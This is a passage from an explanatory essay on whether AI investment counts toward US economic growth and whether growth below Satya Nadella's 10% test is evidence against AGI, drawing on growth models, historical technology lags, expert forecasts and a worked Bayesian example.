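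Neither estimate shows that AI added nothing. Chinn's figures leave out the construction of data centers and power stations, which employs American workers. Some of the imports may have gone into storage. Kommersant links the surge to a 15% tariff on polysilicon products, due to take effect on December 4, which gave companies a reason to buy early. Stored equipment counts as inventory, which neither estimate of AI spending includes. Still, most of the quarter's 4.3% came from outside AI. Consumer spending alone contributed 2.5 points on the first estimate (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*).

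Some of that consumer spending may also depend on AI, because enthusiasm for AI has raised stock prices and richer shareholders spend more. In Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), Chinn cites a study by Bigot and Espic that attributes about half of 2025's consumption growth to rising wealth. That would be roughly two thirds of a percentage point of GDP growth, but AI is only one reason household wealth rose. Knightley's estimate is lower, with extra spending since late 2022 equal to about 0.44% of GDP. This effect on spending could be as large as the net effect of AI investment itself, and it depends entirely on what investors expect AI to earn.

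### Does investment-led growth count?

The obvious reason not to count AI investment is Nadella's supply-side condition, because GDP doesn't distinguish building ahead of demand from building to meet it. A data center adds the same amount to GDP in the quarter it is built whether it ends up empty or full. Soto and colleagues accordingly treat data center construction as a sign of "anticipated computing demand". Growth from this construction reflects technology companies' sales expectations, which may be wrong.

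The benefits to other industries are also hard to find so far. Soto and colleagues compared productivity in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity grew somewhat faster in the most exposed industries, but the trends had been fairly steady, with no clear break that would point to AI. They described the evidence as consistent with "a buildout phase".

The first argument for counting AI investment is that investment is real output. Electricians, engineers and programmers did the work, and the country has buildings and software that it lacked before. A new car factory counts toward growth before it sells a car, and it's hard to see why a data center shouldn't.

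There also appears to be demand for the data centers companies are building. Carpinelli and colleagues found that existing AI data centers were running at close to full capacity. They calculated that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building and cooling. At cloud companies' listed prices, a fully rented rack would bring in between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year, against operating costs of about $0.2 million, so it could pay for itself within a year. However, large customers negotiate discounts, and prices may fall as capacity grows.

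AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent a large share of this computing power, and they have paid for much of it with investors' money, some of which came from the cloud companies themselves. So full data centers show that AI developers want computing power, but not that the industries using AI are growing.

When a household pays for a chatbot, the payment counts as consumption and adds to GDP. When an insurer pays $1 million for AI services, the payment is a business cost, and statisticians subtract it from the insurer's output to avoid counting it twice. If the insurer handles the same claims as before at the same prices, GDP doesn't change. GDP rises only if the insurer produces more, or if the workers and money freed by AI are used to produce something elsewhere. If AI spreads through the economy as Nadella described, its contribution to GDP would therefore show up mostly in its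 customers' output.

AI sales are still small relative to the US economy. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate the AI sector's own output at about $250 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.8% of US GDP. They also estimate that this output grew by about 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality, but this figure mostly reflects how much more AI work a dollar buys, which official statistics were never designed to capture.

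The builders have some historical support. At the height of Britain's railway mania in 1847, railway construction absorbed around 6 or 7% of national income. Many shareholders lost money, but the lines carried passengers and freight for generations. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors after the first power stations opened. Anyone judging either technology by its early contribution to growth would have seen mainly construction.

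The comparison is weaker than it looks, however, because a railway line is still usable if its traffic takes thirty years to arrive, while the owner of an AI chip may want to replace it after five. If customers take as long to adapt to AI as they did to electricity, companies will have to buy the equipment several times before the wider gains arrive.

On balance, this spending belongs in the growth figure but doesn't meet Nadella's condition about where growth should come from. The spending would start to meet that condition if output rose in the industries that rent the machines.

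Even if AI were credited with all US growth since the start of 2025, the United States would be far from 10%. Growth in the best quarter, the third of 2026, was an annualized 4.3%.

Data centers couldn't plausibly supply the difference either. If the rest of the economy contributed 2 points, AI investment would have to contribute 8. Because that investment makes up 4% of GDP, it would have to triple in a single year, from about $1.3 trillion to nearly $4 trillion, even if none of the increase went to imports. If 70 cents of every extra dollar went abroad, as in the server example, spending would have to become nearly eight times as large. Spending grew at a record annualized rate of 36% in the first quarter of 2025.

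## Does growth below 10% show that AGI is absent or far off?

People use Nadella's test to claim both that 10% growth would show AGI had arrived and that growth below 10% shows it hasn't. The second claim is the one that matters in 2026, but it is weaker. Slow growth is good evidence that AGI isn't yet doing a large share of the world's work, but poor evidence about whether a laboratory has built AGI or will build it soon.

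### Would 10% growth mean that AGI had arrived?

Patel's comparison of the gains with the world's $60 trillion wage bill suggests that it would, and compounding strengthens his argument. If a $100 trillion economy grew at 10% a year instead of 3%, its annual output would be about $7 trillion higher after one year and $58 trillion higher after six, which is nearly as much as the initial wage bill.

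It is hard to see what besides AGI could keep the whole world growing at 10%, since neither catching up with richer countries nor rebounding from a recession could do so.

AI might still get the world to 10% without being AGI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a cautious version of GATE, a simulation of AI and the economy built by the research group Epoch AI. In that version, world growth reaches 12% when AI can do 40% of the tasks people do at work. Sustained growth of 10% would therefore show that AI had taken over a great deal of work, but not that it could do the full range of cognitive work.

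AGI might also arrive without producing 10% growth. RAND compared two scenarios, one where AI only assists people and one where it can replace workers completely. Annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average in the second scenario, a figure RAND treats as an upper bound. With that difference, growth would pass 10% only if AI assistance alone raised it above 6.2%.

### Why AGI might bring explosive growth

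An economy can reinvest its output in more machines but not in more workers. If AI could replace workers, it would remove that limit. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines what might follow. It defines explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a single year.

Their main model is:

output = A × K^β

A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, which now includes AI workers. The economy invests output in more capital and in research, which raises A, though with diminishing returns because new ideas get harder to find. Growth keeps accelerating if r + β exceeds 1, where r is the returns to research. The best US estimate of r is about 0.32, so β must exceed 0.68. If doubling every machine and AI worker doubles output, β is 1, well above that threshold.

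Cheap AI workers could make growth explosive even if technology stood still. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware to match one human worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output could expand its workforce fast enough to grow by 30% a year. But the $15,000 depends on a guess about how much computing the human brain does. If the true figure is ten times higher, which is also within the range experts consider plausible, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by the end of this century, so slow growth in 2026 doesn't contradict their forecast.

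*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) adds a feedback loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI do more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output pays for more computing power. Using the model's default settings, Potlogea and Ho found that growth could exceed 20% once AI could do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% required automating 50 to 70% of tasks.

GATE's default run also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which its developers call extremely unlikely. It has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, many times actual spending. The model doesn't explicitly include the slow spread of technology through firms. Someone who took it literally would conclude from 3% growth that AI can't yet do anything close to 30% of tasks, but a reader who thinks firms adopt technology slowly could conclude very little from that growth about what AI can do.

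### Why bottlenecks could keep growth slow

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, gives the classic reason for doubting explosive growth. When farming became far more productive, food got cheaper but people didn't eat proportionally more, so farming shrank as a share of the economy and spending moved to services that were harder to make more productive. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, an economy can automate a constant fraction of its remaining tasks every year, approach full automation, and still grow at a steady, ordinary rate.

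Suppose half of an economy's workers do office tasks and half do hands-on tasks, and every product needs equal amounts of both. AI makes the office tasks free, but nothing can speed up or replace the hands-on work. If all the office workers retrain for hands-on jobs, output doubles and then stops rising, because nobody is left to move. If they stay unemployed, output doesn't rise at all.

The doubling is a ceiling only because this economy can't use extra office work to make up for scarce hands-on work. Economists measure that flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when inputs must stay in fixed proportions. Formulas from Erdil and Besiroglu and from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give these results when half of all tasks become free:

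| Elasticity of substitution | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers all move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No change | Output doubles |
| 0.5 | Output doubles | Output quadruples |

A single doubling of output could still pass Nadella's test for a while. It would add about 10% a year to growth if spread over seven years, but only a little over 2% if spread over thirty.

Jones and Tonetti apply this reasoning to AI that does cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, making all of that work free would raise GDP by only about 19% (they give 18%). But this calculation assumes that displaced workers add nothing to the output of other tasks. If they all found other work and were just as productive there, the gain would be closer to 80%, or about 6% a year over a decade, so what happens to displaced workers could matter more for growth than the AI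 itself.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth in income per person. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have, it passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, then explodes before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that even the fast scenario underestimates the speed of automation, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

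Past growth supports the slower scenario. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes Charles Jones's point that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth didn't speed up. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that limit overall output.

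The historical record is a weaker guide to AGI, though, because no earlier invention could replace workers in general. Both camps expect explosive growth if machines can do everything, but they disagree about how much essential work will be left to people, and for how long. Since AGI refers to the ability to do cognitive work, it could arrive while nursing, wiring and construction still need people, so explosive growth would probably require good robots as well.

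In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on each. His evidence on savings came from early chatbots, before AI agents could take on long tasks, so the estimate is best read as a forecast for the AI of that time rather than for AGI. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach with different inputs and estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, roughly ten times as much.

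In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected a productivity gain of about 0.55% over a decade, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He also said that very large productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". That puts him closer to Nadella than his reputation suggests, since he too would expect AGI to make a visible difference to productivity.

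### The delay between invention and growth

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained why electricity took so long to raise productivity. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. A typical factory had one large steam engine that turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Early adopters replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

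The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own electric motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, often in cheaper single-story buildings. This usually required a new factory, and it made no sense to scrap an old one that still worked. Electric motors supplied about half of factory power by around 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew rapidly in the 1920s.

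Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US labor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, even though firms bought millions of computers in that period. It then grew by nearly 3% a year for the next decade. But neither technology brought growth close to 10%. These cases explain why a payoff might be late, but they don't show that a huge one is coming.

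Nadella himself expected a delay. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he described how multinational companies prepared forecasts before personal computers. Offices sent faxes, somebody copied the numbers into a memo, and the forecast arrived perhaps just in time for the next quarter. Spreadsheets and email helped only once people changed the whole procedure. He expected AI to require the same kind of change across office work. He also said nobody could deploy very capable AI until a human accepted legal liability for what it did.

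AI could spread faster than electric motors did. An office that already has computers doesn't need a new building to use AI, and a capable enough AI could help redesign the work. But even with better models, hospitals still have to settle who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. The delay seems likely to be shorter than forty years but, for most of the economy, longer than one or two.

### What GDP leaves out

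GDP values services at what people pay, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to household consumption, however useful it is. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of value in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up the tools for a month.

That is a large benefit, but only about 0.3% of US GDP. Free services also existed long before AI, so the uncounted benefits could hide an acceleration in growth only if they increased. To turn 2.3% growth into 10%, they would have to rise by roughly $2.5 trillion in a single year.

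Health could eventually matter more. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based medical research might give people alive today decades of extra healthy life. GDP would count the drugs and the doctors' time, but not the value of the extra years. People could therefore be far better off even if growth stayed below Nadella's 10%. There is no sign yet of a health gain on that scale.

### Who says AGI is here or near?

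People who say AGI already exists generally mean something that could exist without speeding up economic growth. In a February 2026 comment in Nature, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that current AI already has general intelligence because it matches the breadth and depth people expect of an individual human. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, when AI would be able to start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang said AGI had been achieved, but added that the company needn't last.

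Most forecasts that AGI is near don't predict fast growth now. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and one test he has suggested is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. In November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg. Legg defines minimal AGI as an AI that can do the cognitive things people typically can, which is a much lower bar than discovering relativity. Weak growth in 2026 is compatible with both forecasts.

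Two other AI executives have made claims with more economic content. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company knew how to build AGI, and that AI agents might "materially change the output of companies" that year. Most executives in the February 2026 survey reported no effect from AI, which is evidence against such a change at the typical company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that what he calls powerful AI could be one or two years away and that sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year might be possible. Nadella's test fits Amodei's claim best, but it is too early to check it.

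In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will arrive more slowly, at a pace set by changes in people and organizations. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, growth figures reflect how fast institutions adapt at least as much as they reflect what AI can do.

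Most economists seem to expect growth below 10% even with very capable AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, completed in February 2026, of 69 economists, along with AI experts and experienced forecasters. The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI beats every software engineer, can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, and controls robots that do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. In that scenario, the median economist forecast US growth of 3.5%. Their 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

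Adoption delays make a forecast of 3.5% growth reasonable for 2030. The same forecast is harder to defend for 2050, because two decades of robots that can do nearly all industrial work should remove most of the bottlenecks. Still, the survey shows that many economists would not be surprised to see 3% growth alongside AGI.

### How much should slow growth change the odds?

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possibility after seeing slow growth. This is the possibility's initial probability times the chance of slow growth if it were true, divided by the total of these products for all the possibilities. The numbers below are illustrative, and "slow" means world growth below 5%.

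| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of slow growth | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists and firms use it widely | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| AGI exists but is new or little used | 20% | 90% | 21% |
| AGI doesn't exist yet | 70% | 95% | 78% |

The probability of widely used AGI falls from 10% to about 1% (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, divided by a total of 0.855). The probability of AGI that is new or little used barely changes, because slow growth is almost as likely with it as without any AGI. The overall probability that AGI exists falls from 30% to 22%, and the drop in the probability of widely used AGI accounts for almost all of that change.

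The result depends heavily on the 10% chance of slow growth in the first row, which assumes that widely used AGI would usually bring fast growth. Someone persuaded by the bottleneck argument might put that chance at 60%. The probability of widely used AGI would then fall only from 10% to about 7%, so slow growth would be very weak evidence against it.

AGI that arrives in 2028 belongs in the last row, together with AGI that arrives in 2080 or never. Growth in 2026 is weak evidence for distinguishing between these possibilities, unless growth speeds up well before AGI arrives, as it does in GATE. Slow growth will become stronger evidence as time passes. If Legg is right about 2028 and the world economy is still growing at 3% in 2040, it will be hard to argue that AGI is too new to have made a difference.
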